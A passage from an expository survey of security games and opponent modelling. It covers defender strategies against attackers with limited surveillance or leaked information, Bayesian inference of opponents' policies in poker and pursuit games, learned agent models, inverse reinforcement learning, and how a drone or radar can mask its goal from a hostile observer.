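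An and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets. The targets are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker if the guard is elsewhere, and nothing if the guard is there. The game is zero-sum, and every *α* is 0. Suppose that the defender guards target 1 with probability *x* and that the attacker watches for one day. If it sees the guard at target 1, it gives target 1 a 2/3 chance of having a guard next time. It therefore expects 0.33 from target 1 and 0.66 from target 2, and attacks target 2. If it sees the guard at target 2, it attacks target 1. The defender's expected utility is

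−0.99*x*² − (1 − *x*)²

which is at best about −0.497, when *x* is close to 0.5.

Now let the attacker watch for two days. If the guard is at a different target each day, the attacker considers both targets equally well protected and chooses target 1, because it is worth slightly more. It attacks target 2 only if it has seen the guard at target 1 on both days, which happens with probability *x*². The defender's utility becomes

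−0.99*x* × *x*² − (1 − *x*)(1 − *x*²)

The best choice of *x* is now about 0.61, and the defender's utility rises to about −0.469. The same calculation for other lengths of surveillance gives:

| Days watched | Best chance of guarding target 1 | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.497 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.469 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.497 |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.487 |
| Policy fully known | 0.50 | −0.497 |

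A second day of watching makes the attacker worse off, even though the game is zero-sum. Extra information never lowers the score a player can guarantee itself in such a game, and that remains true here. With or without watching, the attacker could guarantee itself 0.497 by choosing target 1 with probability 0.497 and target 2 otherwise. It gets less after two days because it follows a fixed rule that the defender knows. The rule starts from the belief that the defender is equally likely to use any mixed strategy, and the defender has picked its strategy to exploit that belief. The defender knows that the attacker will go to target 1 if the two days give conflicting evidence, so it benefits from guarding target 1 more.

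More surveillance can also reduce the number of targets the defender should protect. Suppose one guard is shared among three targets, two worth 1.3 each and a third worth 1. If the attacker watches for two days, the defender should guard the third target about 16% of the time, because an attacker that has seen the guard once at each of the other two will attack it. If the attacker watches for three days, no set of observations makes the third target the most attractive, so the defender can ignore it. An and colleagues warn that a defender that relies on such details could do very badly if it is slightly wrong about how long the attacker watched.

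### How much a defender can gain from the attacker's ignorance

To find out how large the effect is in less contrived games, An and colleagues generated 100 random ones, most of them with five targets and one guard. Each side's payoff for a success was between 0 and 100 and its payoff for a failure between −100 and 0, drawn separately for the two sides, so the games were not zero-sum. They compared defenders that planned for a certain number of days of surveillance with a defender that planned for an attacker with full knowledge. These are some of the average losses, compared with a defender that knew the right number of days:

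| Days the attacker really watched | Defender assumed 1 day | Assumed 5 days | Assumed 10 days | Assumed full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Planning for an attacker with full knowledge hurt the defender considerably, and overestimating the length of surveillance generally did less harm than underestimating it by the same amount. In the full set of results for one to ten days of surveillance, the defender did worse by guessing the length than by assuming the attacker knew everything whenever the guess was at least seven days too low.

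These losses are so large partly because the simulated attacker learned very slowly. By default, *α* was 10 for each of the five deployments, so the attacker began as if it had already watched a perfectly even patrol for 55 days. After ten real days, its observations made up only 10/65, or about 15%, of the evidence behind its belief. The defender knew this and could exploit it. When An and colleagues gave the attacker a more sensible initial belief, based on the best policy for a zero-sum version of the game, planning for limited surveillance still helped, but by less. It also had a clear advantage in a test that used real payoffs from the ARMOR system for one dog team and eight terminals at the Los Angeles airport, although the attacker's way of learning was still an assumption.

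A defender rarely knows how long an attacker will watch. An and colleagues suggest estimating this by assuming that each day of surveillance carries a fixed penalty for the attacker, from delay and the risk of capture, and then searching for the day after which watching longer is no longer worth the penalty. As they raised the penalty in simulations, the attacker watched for less time and the defender did better.

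### When limited surveillance doesn't matter

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that many defenders don't need to model surveillance at all. Their "lazy" defender prepares for an attacker that knows its policy. They compare it with an ideal defender that knows the attacker will make exactly *k* observations and prepares perfectly for that. The attacker has no initial belief and simply treats the frequencies it has seen as the true probabilities. If the game is zero-sum, utilities lie between −1 and 1, and each of *m* guards can cover up to *d* targets at once, the lazy defender's utility is lower than the ideal defender's by at most

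2√(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) + 2/(*mdk* + 1)

The lazy policy guarantees the value of the game against any attacker, including a badly informed one, so the proof only needs to show that the ideal policy can't earn much more than this value. The attacker's record of *k* deployments is itself a mixed strategy, in which the probability of each deployment is the frequency with which the attacker saw it. The attacker plays a best response to that mixed strategy, and no mixed strategy earns the defender more than the value against a best response. If the true coverage of the attacked target exceeds the recorded coverage by at most *ε*, the defender's true utility can exceed the value by at most 2*ε*. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, the chance of a larger error at any one target is at most *e* to the power −2*ε*²*k*.

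Only the *mdk* + 1 most valuable targets matter, even if there are thousands of targets and the attacker's record might be badly wrong about at least one of them. In *k* observations, *m* guards that each cover *d* targets can appear at no more than *mdk* targets. At least one of the *mdk* + 1 most valuable targets therefore never has a guard in the attacker's record, and the attacker prefers that target to any less valuable one. Setting *ε* to √(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) then gives the formula.

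For one guard that covers one target at a time, the formula gives the limits in the middle column below. The last column shows roughly how much the lazy defender loses in an example that Blum and colleagues constructed to show that the loss can be real:

| Observations | Most the lazy defender can lose | Loss in the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 365 | 0.26 | 0.008 |
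| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

Since utilities can differ by at most 2, a limit of 0.88 after 20 observations is a weak guarantee. The limit falls slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. It hardly depends on the number of guards. With ten guards that each cover two targets, the limit after a year of daily observations is 0.31 instead of 0.26. The true loss may be far smaller than the limit. In the game with targets worth 1 and 0.99, the formula gives no limit after only two days of watching, but the lazy defender loses only about 0.028.

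In the constructed example, half the targets carry high stakes and half carry almost none, and the defender can protect only one half at a time. The lazy defender chooses by tossing a fair coin, which gives it a utility of 0. The ideal defender protects the important half slightly more than half the time. This difference is small enough that the attacker has about a 16% chance of missing it. If it does, it attacks an important target, which is more likely than not to be guarded. As the number of observations *k* grows, the difference has to shrink, so the defender's gain falls in proportion to 1/√*k*.

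Blum and colleagues also found that the gap can stay large when the defender covers many targets and the attacker watches very little. Suppose an attacker watches for two nights, and each night the defender picks one of four deployments at random, each covering three of six equally valuable targets. Every target has a guard in two of the four deployments, and no two targets share the same pair. After two nights, the attacker will always have seen at least one target unguarded on both. It attacks that target and meets a guard half the time. A lazy defender responsible for thousands of such targets would spread its guards over all of them and almost never catch the attacker. To fool an attacker this way, the defender has to cover 126 targets at once if the attacker watches for five nights, and 92,378 if it watches for ten.

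The result fails completely if the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose that one guard protects two sites that an attacker values equally. The defender gains 1 if it catches the attacker at the first site and loses nothing if it misses the attacker there. At the second site, it gains nothing from a catch and loses 1 from a miss. A defender that expects a fully informed attacker to break ties in its favour might guard each site half the time. A real attacker will happen to see one site guarded slightly less than the other, go to each site half the time on average, and leave the defender with a utility of 0. If the defender guards the first site slightly less than half the time, an attacker that watches for long enough will almost always go there, and the defender's utility will be close to 1/2. (Blum and colleagues print this adjustment with the opposite sign, which would send the attacker to the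 second site.)

This is the main reason the theorem doesn't conflict with the losses of 26 to 49 points in An and colleagues' experiments, whose games weren't zero-sum. The attacker's initial belief also matters. Suppose one guard protects targets worth 1 and 0.5 in a zero-sum game, and the attacker starts with *α* = 1,000 for both deployments. It will keep attacking the first target unless it sees the guard there on at least 1,002 days in a row. A defender that knows this can leave the guard there and lose nothing to an attacker that watches for 1,000 days. The lazy defender guards the first target only two-thirds of the time and loses 0.33, nearly twice the theorem's limit of 0.17. The theorem doesn't cover such an attacker, because it assumes that attackers believe what they see.

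Real attackers may choose imperfectly, and they may anchor, which means staying too close to an initial estimate. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, tested defence policies on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in total under four conditions that differed in what they could observe. The policies that earned the defender significantly more allowed for both tendencies. Observations can also be inaccurate, and guards may not carry out the policy exactly. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* reports that earlier policies perform poorly under either kind of noise, and presents an algorithm called RECON that allows for both.

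### Does the defender need to know whether anyone is watching?

If the attacker doesn't watch at all, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker learns the defender's policy before acting, it is the defender's best commitment in a Stackelberg game. The two solutions coincide in zero-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many other security games too, the defender's best commitment is also one of its Nash strategies, so it can use the same policy whether or not anyone is watching. The result requires that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. An air marshal who has to fly both legs of a round trip may break this condition. The result can also fail if the attacker may strike several targets at once. In their simulations, the guards' schedules caused very few failures, but there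 were many when the attacker could strike several targets.

For the remaining cases, *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) includes the defender's uncertainty about being watched in the game itself. Its algorithm alternates between solving a Nash problem and a Stackelberg problem.

Some defences are visible and others aren't. An observer can count uniformed officers but may not know how many others are in plain clothes. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives an example in which the defender chooses among four courses of action and the attacker between two. The first number in each pair is the defender's payoff:

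| | Attacker plays A | Attacker plays B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| *b* | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| *c* | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| *d* | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker can't observe the defender, the defender always does best to play *a*. The attacker expects this and plays B, so the defender gets 2. If the attacker can observe everything, the defender can make a habit of playing *a* and *b* half the time each. The attacker is then willing to play A, and the defender averages 6.5.

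Now suppose that an observer can't tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. The defender can no longer build a reputation for playing *b*, because it would always rather play *a* and nobody would notice. Its best option is to play *a* and *d* half the time each, while the attacker divides its choices equally between A and B, which gives the defender 3.5. If the attacker played A more than half the time, the defender would secretly switch from *d* to *c*, and the attacker would regret its choice. The defender in this game therefore wants the attacker to see as much as possible of its habits, though it doesn't follow that it would want the attacker to see its current choice.

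### A glimpse of tonight's deployment

In most security games, the attacker can't see which targets are actually guarded at the time of the attack. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) considers an attacker that finds out whether one particular target is guarded, for instance from an insider or by walking past. In the paper's example, two guards protect four targets in a zero-sum game. The defender gets 1 if it stops an attack on target 1 or 2 and −2 if it doesn't. For target 3 or 4, it gets 2 if it stops the attack and −1 if it doesn't. Without a leak, the defender's best policy covers targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives it an expected utility of 0 whichever target is attacked.

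Many mixed strategies produce these coverage probabilities, and without a leak they are all equally good. Suppose that the defender covers targets 1 and 2 together with probability 2/3, and targets 3 and 4 together otherwise. If the attacker finds a guard at target 1, it knows that targets 3 and 4 have none, and the defender gets −1. If it finds no guard there, it attacks target 1 and the defender gets −2. The defender's average has fallen from 0 to

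2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−2) = −4/3

Xu and colleagues compare this with a strategy that uses all six pairs of targets, and with the best possible strategy for this leak:

| How the two guards choose their targets | Utility without a leak | Utility if the attacker sees target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (2/3), 3 and 4 (1/3) | 0 | −4/3 |
| 1 and 2 (10/27), 3 and 4 (1/27), each other pair (4/27) | 0 | −8/9 |
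| 1 and 2 (5/9), 1 and 3 (2/9), 1 and 4 (2/9) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

When the defender uses all six pairs, the attacker learns much less about the other targets from seeing a guard at target 1. Given a guard there, target 2 has a guard with probability 5/9, and targets 3 and 4 each have one with probability 2/9. The defender gets −1/3 instead of −1, whichever of these three targets the attacker chooses.

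The leak harms the defender in two ways. First, the attacker can attack target 1 whenever it has no guard, which contributes 1/3 × (−2) = −2/3 to the average in both of the strategies that cover target 1 two-thirds of the time. Second, because the guards' positions are correlated, observing target 1 also tells the attacker something about the other targets. This second loss is 2/3 when the guards work in fixed pairs and 2/9 when they use all six pairs. Better mixing can't remove it entirely, because when one of the two guards is at target 1, only one remains for the other three targets, whose usual coverage probabilities add up to 4/3.

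The best strategy avoids both losses by always keeping a guard at target 1, so the attacker learns nothing from the leak. But this leaves too little cover for the other targets. Even when no leak occurs, the defender gets −1/3, which is 1/3 less than it would get without protecting against the leak.

### Why the best response to a leak is hard to compute

Without a leak, the defender needs only the probability of covering each target. If there is a leak, it also needs the probability that both targets in each pair are guarded at the same time. It can't choose these probabilities freely, because some mixed strategy has to produce them. With 20 targets and 10 guards, there are 184,756 possible deployments to randomize over.

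Algorithms for large security games usually start with a few deployments and repeatedly search for another worth adding. Xu and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard when any target may leak, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They show that the search can encode the densest-subgraph problem, which is to find the *k* points in a network with the most links among them. If each target is a point and each link is a bonus for covering two targets together, the best deployment of *k* guards covers the *k* points with the most links among them. The search is manageable when only a few known targets can leak, because an algorithm can try every way of covering those targets and then easily fill in the rest.

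In a simpler remedy, the defender keeps the coverage probabilities that are best without a leak and, among all mixed strategies with those probabilities, chooses the one with the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. Entropy is the sum of −*θ* ln *θ* over all deployments, where *θ* is the probability of each deployment. Xu and colleagues show that this strategy gives each target a weight and makes the probability of a deployment proportional to the product of its targets' weights. Their algorithm therefore doesn't have to list every deployment. It goes through the targets one at a time and randomly selects whether to cover each, using a table of the total weight of the choices still open.

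In the four-target example, the maximum-entropy strategy covers targets 1 and 2 together with probability 0.385, targets 3 and 4 together with probability 0.052, and each other pair with probability 0.141. The defender then gets about −0.91 under the leak, which is much better than −4/3 and almost as good as −8/9. This is still well below −1/3 because the method never moves guards towards the target that leaks.

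Xu and colleagues tested defense strategies on checkpoint data from the Los Angeles airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. A traditional scheduling method, which mixes at most 21 deployments when there are 20 targets, lost heavily even though information about only one target leaked. The best strategy reduced the loss to about half of the traditional method's in the simulated games and to about 65% of it on the airport data. The defender lost more when the attacker chose which target to inspect than when the target was chosen at random. When any target might leak, the maximum-entropy strategy was almost as good as the best strategy and took seconds to compute instead of about three minutes. When only five known targets could leak, the best strategy gave the defender nearly the same utility as having no leak, so it was worth the extra computation.

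### Hidden sensors and attackers that change course

Intruders who have to cross a network of corridors or links face similar problems. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker that sees where the sensors are, one that knows only the probabilities with which the defender places them, and one that knows neither. In one example, the defender has a single perfect sensor for two separate routes to two targets. For each attack, the defender gets 1 if the sensor detects it and −1 if not, while the attacker gets −1 if detected and 3 if not. If the attacker can see the sensor, it takes the other route and the defender gets −1. If the defender places the sensor by a coin toss and the attacker knows only the odds, the attacker's best choice is to attack along both routes. The sensor catches one attack and misses the other,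 so the defender gets 0. Hiding the sensor's position therefore raises the defender's payoff by 1, even though the attacker knows the odds.

Hiding the realised deployment can also make the attacker's best route harder to compute. An attacker that sees every sensor can multiply the chances of slipping past each one. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so any standard shortest-path program will find the safest route. Multiplying no longer works if the attacker knows only the probabilities, because the sensors' positions are correlated, as the guards' were in Xu and colleagues' example. Suppose the defender tosses one coin and puts perfect sensors on both doors of a corridor if it lands heads and on neither if it lands tails. Each door has a sensor half the time, so multiplying would give the intruder a 1/4 chance of getting through, but the true chance is 1/2 because either both doors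 have sensors or neither does. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best response in this setting is NP-hard, though this doesn't guarantee safety, since an NP-hard problem can still be easy to solve for a small building. The defender's problem is also NP-hard, but on networks small enough to solve exactly, their approximate method came within about 0.5% of the exact solution on average.

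An attacker can also learn during an attack. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that knows the defences in advance and finds out whether each attempt to break through succeeds. The attacker can approach its goal along several paths, each protected by a series of controls such as firewalls and passwords. The defender decides how much time each attempt will take, within a fixed total, and the attacker's reward shrinks as time passes. Many controls become harder to beat after a failed attempt. For example, a login page may start to require extra checks.

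Suppose there are two paths with one control each. The attacker's first attempt on path 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, a second attempt on path 1 with probability 0.6, and the only attempt allowed on path 2 with probability 0.7. An attacker that stays on path 1 succeeds within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. If it switches to path 2 after a failure, this rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. The attacker can fix this whole plan in advance, because it makes a second attempt only if the first fails. With several controls on each path, a success also changes what the attacker should do next, so the number of possible situations grows quickly. Ling and colleagues show that the attacker can still find the best plan efficiently. It calculates a score for each path, called the Gittins index, which depends only on that path's current state, and always makes its next attempt on the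 path with the highest score.

They also measured what happens to a defender that underestimates such an attacker. They prepared one defence for the best possible attacker and another for a greedy attacker that looks only one attempt ahead. In simulated networks with five paths and a moderate time penalty, the results were:

| Defence prepared for | Actual attacker | Attacker's average reward |
|---|---|---|
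| Greedy attacker | Greedy | 0.29 |
| Greedy attacker | Best possible | 0.61 |
| Best possible attacker | Best possible | 0.44 |

A defender that prepared for the greedy attacker would expect to concede 0.29 but would actually concede 0.61. Across all the settings reported for controls of this kind, preparing for the wrong attacker gave the best possible attacker about 1.2 to 2.6 times the reward it could otherwise have had. Each figure is an average over only five synthetic networks. The method also didn't necessarily find the best defence against a greedy attacker, so some of the difference may come from poor optimisation. However, Ling and colleagues prove that even the best defence against a greedy attacker can be arbitrarily exploitable by one that plans ahead.

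## How can an agent infer what it cannot see?

In most surveillance models, the attacker sees every deployment in full and can estimate the defender's strategy just by counting them. Many observers see only some of their opponent's moves, or see the moves but not the private information behind them, such as the cards in a player's hand. They have to infer the current state, or the opponent's policy or goals, from partial evidence.

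These three tasks depend on each other. In the drone chase, for example, the hunter needs some idea of the intruder's policy to estimate its position, and needs to know what the intruder saw to learn its policy from a turn. To infer the intruder's goal, the hunter also has to assume that the intruder is reasonably good at pursuing one.

### Telling two policies apart

Suppose two types of intruder are equally common. At each junction, type A goes left with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of type A by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The hunter wants to be 95% sure that the intruder is type A, which means odds of 19 to 1. Seven left turns in a row would be enough, but a type A intruder turns right one time in five, and each right turn cancels about two left turns.

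Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions. If the intruder really is type A, the logarithm of the odds rises on each move by an average of

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

It has to reach ln 19 ≈ 2.94, which takes about 2.94/0.193 ≈ 15 moves. (The odds first pass 19 to 1 after about 17 moves on average, because the last move usually carries them well past the target.) The average rise per move is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can separate one set of probabilities from another. The same calculation gives:

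| True chance of going left | Alternative to rule out | Average rise per move | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 146 |
| 0.8, hunter misses half the moves at random | 0.5 | 0.096 | 31 |

A move that the hunter misses at random leaves the odds as they were, so random gaps slow the hunter down without misleading it.

Now suppose that the hunter's camera covers only the left branch of each junction and that the intruder is type B. The hunter again misses half the moves, but this time it misses every right turn. If it treats the gaps as random, it multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong type by 1.6 at every sighting, so they reach 27 to 1 after seven sightings, or about 14 moves. A hunter that knows what the camera covers and when the intruder passes each junction loses no information, because it can infer a right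 turn whenever it sees nothing. If it knows what the camera covers but has no idea how many junctions the intruder has passed, it can learn nothing about the type from a list of left turns.

### Folded poker hands

In two-player poker, both players show their cards if neither folds, but usually keep them hidden if either does. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) shows how to infer an opponent's policy from both kinds of hand. If the opponent shows its cards, the likelihood of a candidate policy is proportional to the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the opponent's actions with those cards. If someone folds, the likelihood is proportional to the sum of this product over every set of cards the opponent could have held.

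Kuhn poker, a game with only a jack, a queen and a king, is small enough to work out this inference by hand. Suppose Ann holds the queen and doesn't bet, so Ben is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. He always bets with the king. Ann wants to know whether he is a bold player who also bets with 60% of his jacks, or a cautious one who does so with 20%. A bold Ben bets in (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of these hands and a cautious Ben in 60%. If he bets and she folds without seeing his card, the odds that he is bold rise by a factor of only 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33. If she calls the bet and sees a jack, they rise by a factor of 3. If she sees a king, they don't change.

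If Ben is in fact bold, the calculation used for the intruder gives the number of such hands Ann needs to reach odds of 19 to 1:

| What Ann sees | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| Ben's card in every hand, because she always calls | 15 |
| Whether he bets, and his card in a random 20% of hands | 26 |
| Whether he bets, and his card only if he doesn't bet (20% of hands), because she always folds | 32 |

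If Ann folds whenever Ben bets, she doesn't see his card in 80% of hands. This does more harm than hiding his card in a random 80% of hands, because she never sees a bluff. She sees only the jacks he didn't bet, which she could have deduced anyway, since he always bets with the king.

Ann would do much worse if she only counted the cards she had seen. Every jack she counted would be one that Ben hadn't bet, so she would conclude that he never bluffs. She would then keep folding and never find out she was wrong. Southey and colleagues describe this failure in Vexbot, a leading poker program of the time that relied on observed frequencies. It could estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand, and then fold too often to collect the evidence against this.

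In their tests on a small poker game with six cards, Vexbot won clearly less than their Bayesian programs over 200 hands. But they drew the opponents from the Bayesian programs' own starting beliefs, which they admit is the best possible case for those programs. The two approaches were nearly level in full Texas hold'em. The tests compared whole programs, so they don't show how much of the difference came from folded hands.

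### Situations that never come up

An observer can also lack evidence because the opponent never gets into some situations. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) modelled Orange, a slightly over-aggressive poker program, from a million games against itself and a million against Probe, a simple program that never folds and otherwise calls or raises at random. They could see both players' cards in every game. An earlier method of theirs, which assumed that Orange would call in any situation missing from the data, produced useful counter-policies from the Probe games but not from the self-play games. Orange had so rarely faced the situations an exploiter would want to create that the self-play model of its behaviour there was largely guesswork.

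They then made the method rely on each part of the model according to the number of times, *n*, that Orange had acted in that situation. In one version, the program prepares for an opponent that follows the model with probability up to *n*/(*n* + 1) and otherwise plays as well as it can. After nine observations, this probability is at most 90%. With no observations, it is zero, so the program prepares for an opponent that always plays as well as it can. The new method got useful results from either set of games, although the Probe games were still better.

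Even with unlimited data, a program can settle on the wrong policy if it considers too few candidates. Southey and colleagues' programs compared 1,000 policies drawn at random before play, and one of these dominated the rest in fewer than 20 hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows why such quick certainty can be misleading. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the observer considers only these candidates:

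| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of the three candidates is exactly right. But three typical throws multiply each candidate's likelihood by the product of the probabilities it assigns to them. Candidate 1 has the largest product, so the observer eventually becomes certain of it.

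Ganzfried's own method searches all possible policies for the most probable one, using the folded hands as well as the revealed ones. He tested it in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents with fixed policies. After 3,000 hands, it was winning $0.573 a hand, only $0.003 less than the $0.576 won by a best response to the opponent's true policy. Methods that sampled ten candidate policies were winning between $0.537 and $0.557, and the most profitable equilibrium policy $0.173. The best response also played without seeing the opponent's cards, so the $0.003 is only the amount lost by not knowing the policy. The test also used a small game and weak opponents.

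He proves that the estimate converges on the true policy if, in a share of hands that never shrinks to zero, the player chooses actions whose results can distinguish between all the opponent's possible policies. A player that always makes the best response to its current estimate may not choose such actions often enough. Ann may have to call some bets she expects to lose, just to see Ben's cards.

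### A learned model that uses only the agent's own view

In larger games, researchers train neural networks to make these inferences. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call their method LIAM, for local information agent modelling. It works as follows:

1. At each time step, a network called the encoder receives the agent's own latest observation and previous action. It updates its memory of the episode and outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the evidence so far.
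2. During training, a second network, the decoder, receives the embedding and tries to reconstruct what the other agent is observing and doing at that moment.
3. The training program compares the reconstruction with a recording of what the other agent really observed and did. It penalises the squared error in the observation and adds −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the decoder gave to the action actually taken. This second penalty is about 0.1 if *q* is 0.9 and 2.3 if *q* is 0.1. The program adjusts both networks to reduce the total.
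4. Meanwhile, the agent's policy learns from rewards to choose actions based on the agent's own observation and the embedding.
5. After training, the agent keeps the encoder and no longer needs the decoder. From then on, it uses only its own observations and actions.

An agent can infer part of the hidden state from its partner's behaviour. In one test game, two agents have to reach landmarks of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages. In one episode, an agent first guessed that it was blue and set off for the blue landmark. After trying several messages and watching how its partner reacted, it changed its guess to red, which was correct, and turned round. On average, the decoder identified the agent's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

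The other two games were a foraging game on a 20 × 20 grid, in which the agent could see only four cells in each direction, and a chase in which three predators pursued it. Papoudakis and colleagues prepared ten fixed policies for the other agents in each game. They compared LIAM with an otherwise similar agent that also received the others' real observations and actions during play, and with an agent that had a memory but no explicit model of the others. In all three games, LIAM's average score over five training runs was closer to the fully informed agent's score than to the score of the agent without a model. They report the scores only as learning curves, so the exact gap is unknown.

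In the foraging game and the chase, the other agents could see the whole state, so the fully informed agent in effect saw everything except which policy it was facing. LIAM also predicted the others' actions less accurately in these two games, because its agent often couldn't see them. If the other agents' actions never affect what the agent observes, the method can only learn an average over their possible behaviours.

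### Training without the opponent's recordings

An attacker with black-box access can't simply copy this method, because it has no recordings of what its opponent observed, and the method works less well without them. Papoudakis and colleagues also tested VariBad, an existing method that learns to predict the agent's own future observations and rewards, and it scored lower than LIAM. They then tried six reduced or altered versions of LIAM in the colour game. The version that reconstructed only the agent's own observations and actions did worst. A version that reconstructed the other agent's actions but not its observations also did significantly worse than the full method. That last result is a problem for an outsider, who can film what a drone does much more easily than record what its sensors pick up.

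An attacker that buys its own copy of the drone might be able to use the drone's position and sensor specifications to estimate what it sees. The attacker could also practise against stand-ins it built itself, since it would have their recordings. But Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM only against policies it had trained with, so their results don't show how well it would work against an unfamiliar opponent. Teammates, by contrast, can share their recordings. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) extends LIAM to groups in which every agent is learning and models all the others.

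*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) uses training data that are easier to obtain. Two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid, and a network predicts where the opponent is going. After each practice game, the training program finds where the opponent picked up food and labels that cell as the opponent's goal for the moves leading up to the pickup. The program needs a full view of the practice games, but not the opponent's observations or policy.

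They trained agents that could see either two or five cells around them. On a map with seven pieces of food, where two equally good players should average 3.5 each, the more stable of their two training methods gave these averages:

| Agent | Sees 2 cells | Sees 5 cells |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent model | 2.69 | 3.09 |
| With opponent model | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Trained with the model, predictions blanked out in the test | 2.23 | 3.02 |

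With the wider view, the agent without a model gained 0.40 and the agent with one gained only 0.17, so inferring the opponent's goal may have made up for part of the missing view. But the evidence is thin, because each average comes from three training runs, the opponent's view widened along with the learner's, and no learner saw the whole grid. Blanking out the predictions hurt the agent more when it saw less, as expected if it relied on them, but it also gave the agent an input unlike anything it had trained on.

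The model did not clearly help against an opponent that saw everything and raced to deny the learner the nearest food. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's goal depends on what the learner is about to do, which the learner already knows. Inferring an ordinary forager's goal, by contrast, gives the learner new information.

### Working out goals from behaviour

Petran and Edelkamp can list every possible goal in advance, because each goal is a cell containing food. Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general approach that estimates an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) applied it to data from a combat game with three preset strategies and identified the strategies from the estimated rewards.

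The estimate is rarely unique. Doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change its best policy, and if all the rewards are zero, every policy is equally good. An observer also sees only the choices that the agent happened to face. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a test that economists use to infer shoppers' preferences from what they buy at different prices. To see how it works, suppose that a surveillance drone has 12 litres of fuel a day, and that more time over either of two districts is always useful to it. The wind makes one district more expensive to patrol on the first day and the other on the second:

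| | Fuel per hour, north / south | Hours flown, north / south | Fuel needed for the other day's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 18 litres |
| Day 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 8 | 18 litres |

The drone didn't have enough fuel to fly either plan on the other day, so we can't tell from its choices which plan it prefers. It might care somewhat more about the north, somewhat more about the south, or equally about both. It can't care only about the north, or it would have spent all its fuel there. If it had instead flown 2 hours north and 5 south on day 1, and 5 north and 2 south on day 2, each plan would have needed only 9 litres on the other day. On each day, the drone would have passed up the other plan despite having more than enough fuel for it, so no consistent goal could explain both choices.

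Afriat's theorem turns this into a general test. If an agent's choices never contradict each other in this way, even through a chain of several choices, some goal explains them all. The calculation produces a set of goals that fit. More observations can shrink the set, but even with perfect data, the observer can learn only how the agent ranks its options, not how much more it values one than another.

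### Hiding a goal

An agent that knows someone is watching can take advantage of this ambiguity. Suppose a drone could be heading for either of two sites, both 10 km north of its starting point, one 3 km to the west and the other 3 km to the east. Flying straight to its target would take 10.4 km and reveal the target at once. If it flies due north for the first 5 km and then turns straight toward its target, the trip is only 4% longer. Hiding the target for 8 km adds 11%, and for the full 10 km adds 25%.

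*How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) applies the idea to a radar that adjusts its signals to perform as well as possible, while a hostile target watches those choices to infer the radar's goal. The radar deliberately makes slightly worse choices, so that its true goal only just passes the economists' test for goals that fit its choices. An observer that looks for the best-fitting goal will then probably choose a different one.

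Pattanayak and colleagues use the same method to hide an agent's limits, such as its budget, from an observer that can influence what the agent wants. The agent chooses how much to hide, from 0 to 1, and an algorithm finds the smallest departure from its true budget that hides that much. Hiding more requires a larger departure, from none at 0 to the largest at 1, where the true budget fails the test altogether.

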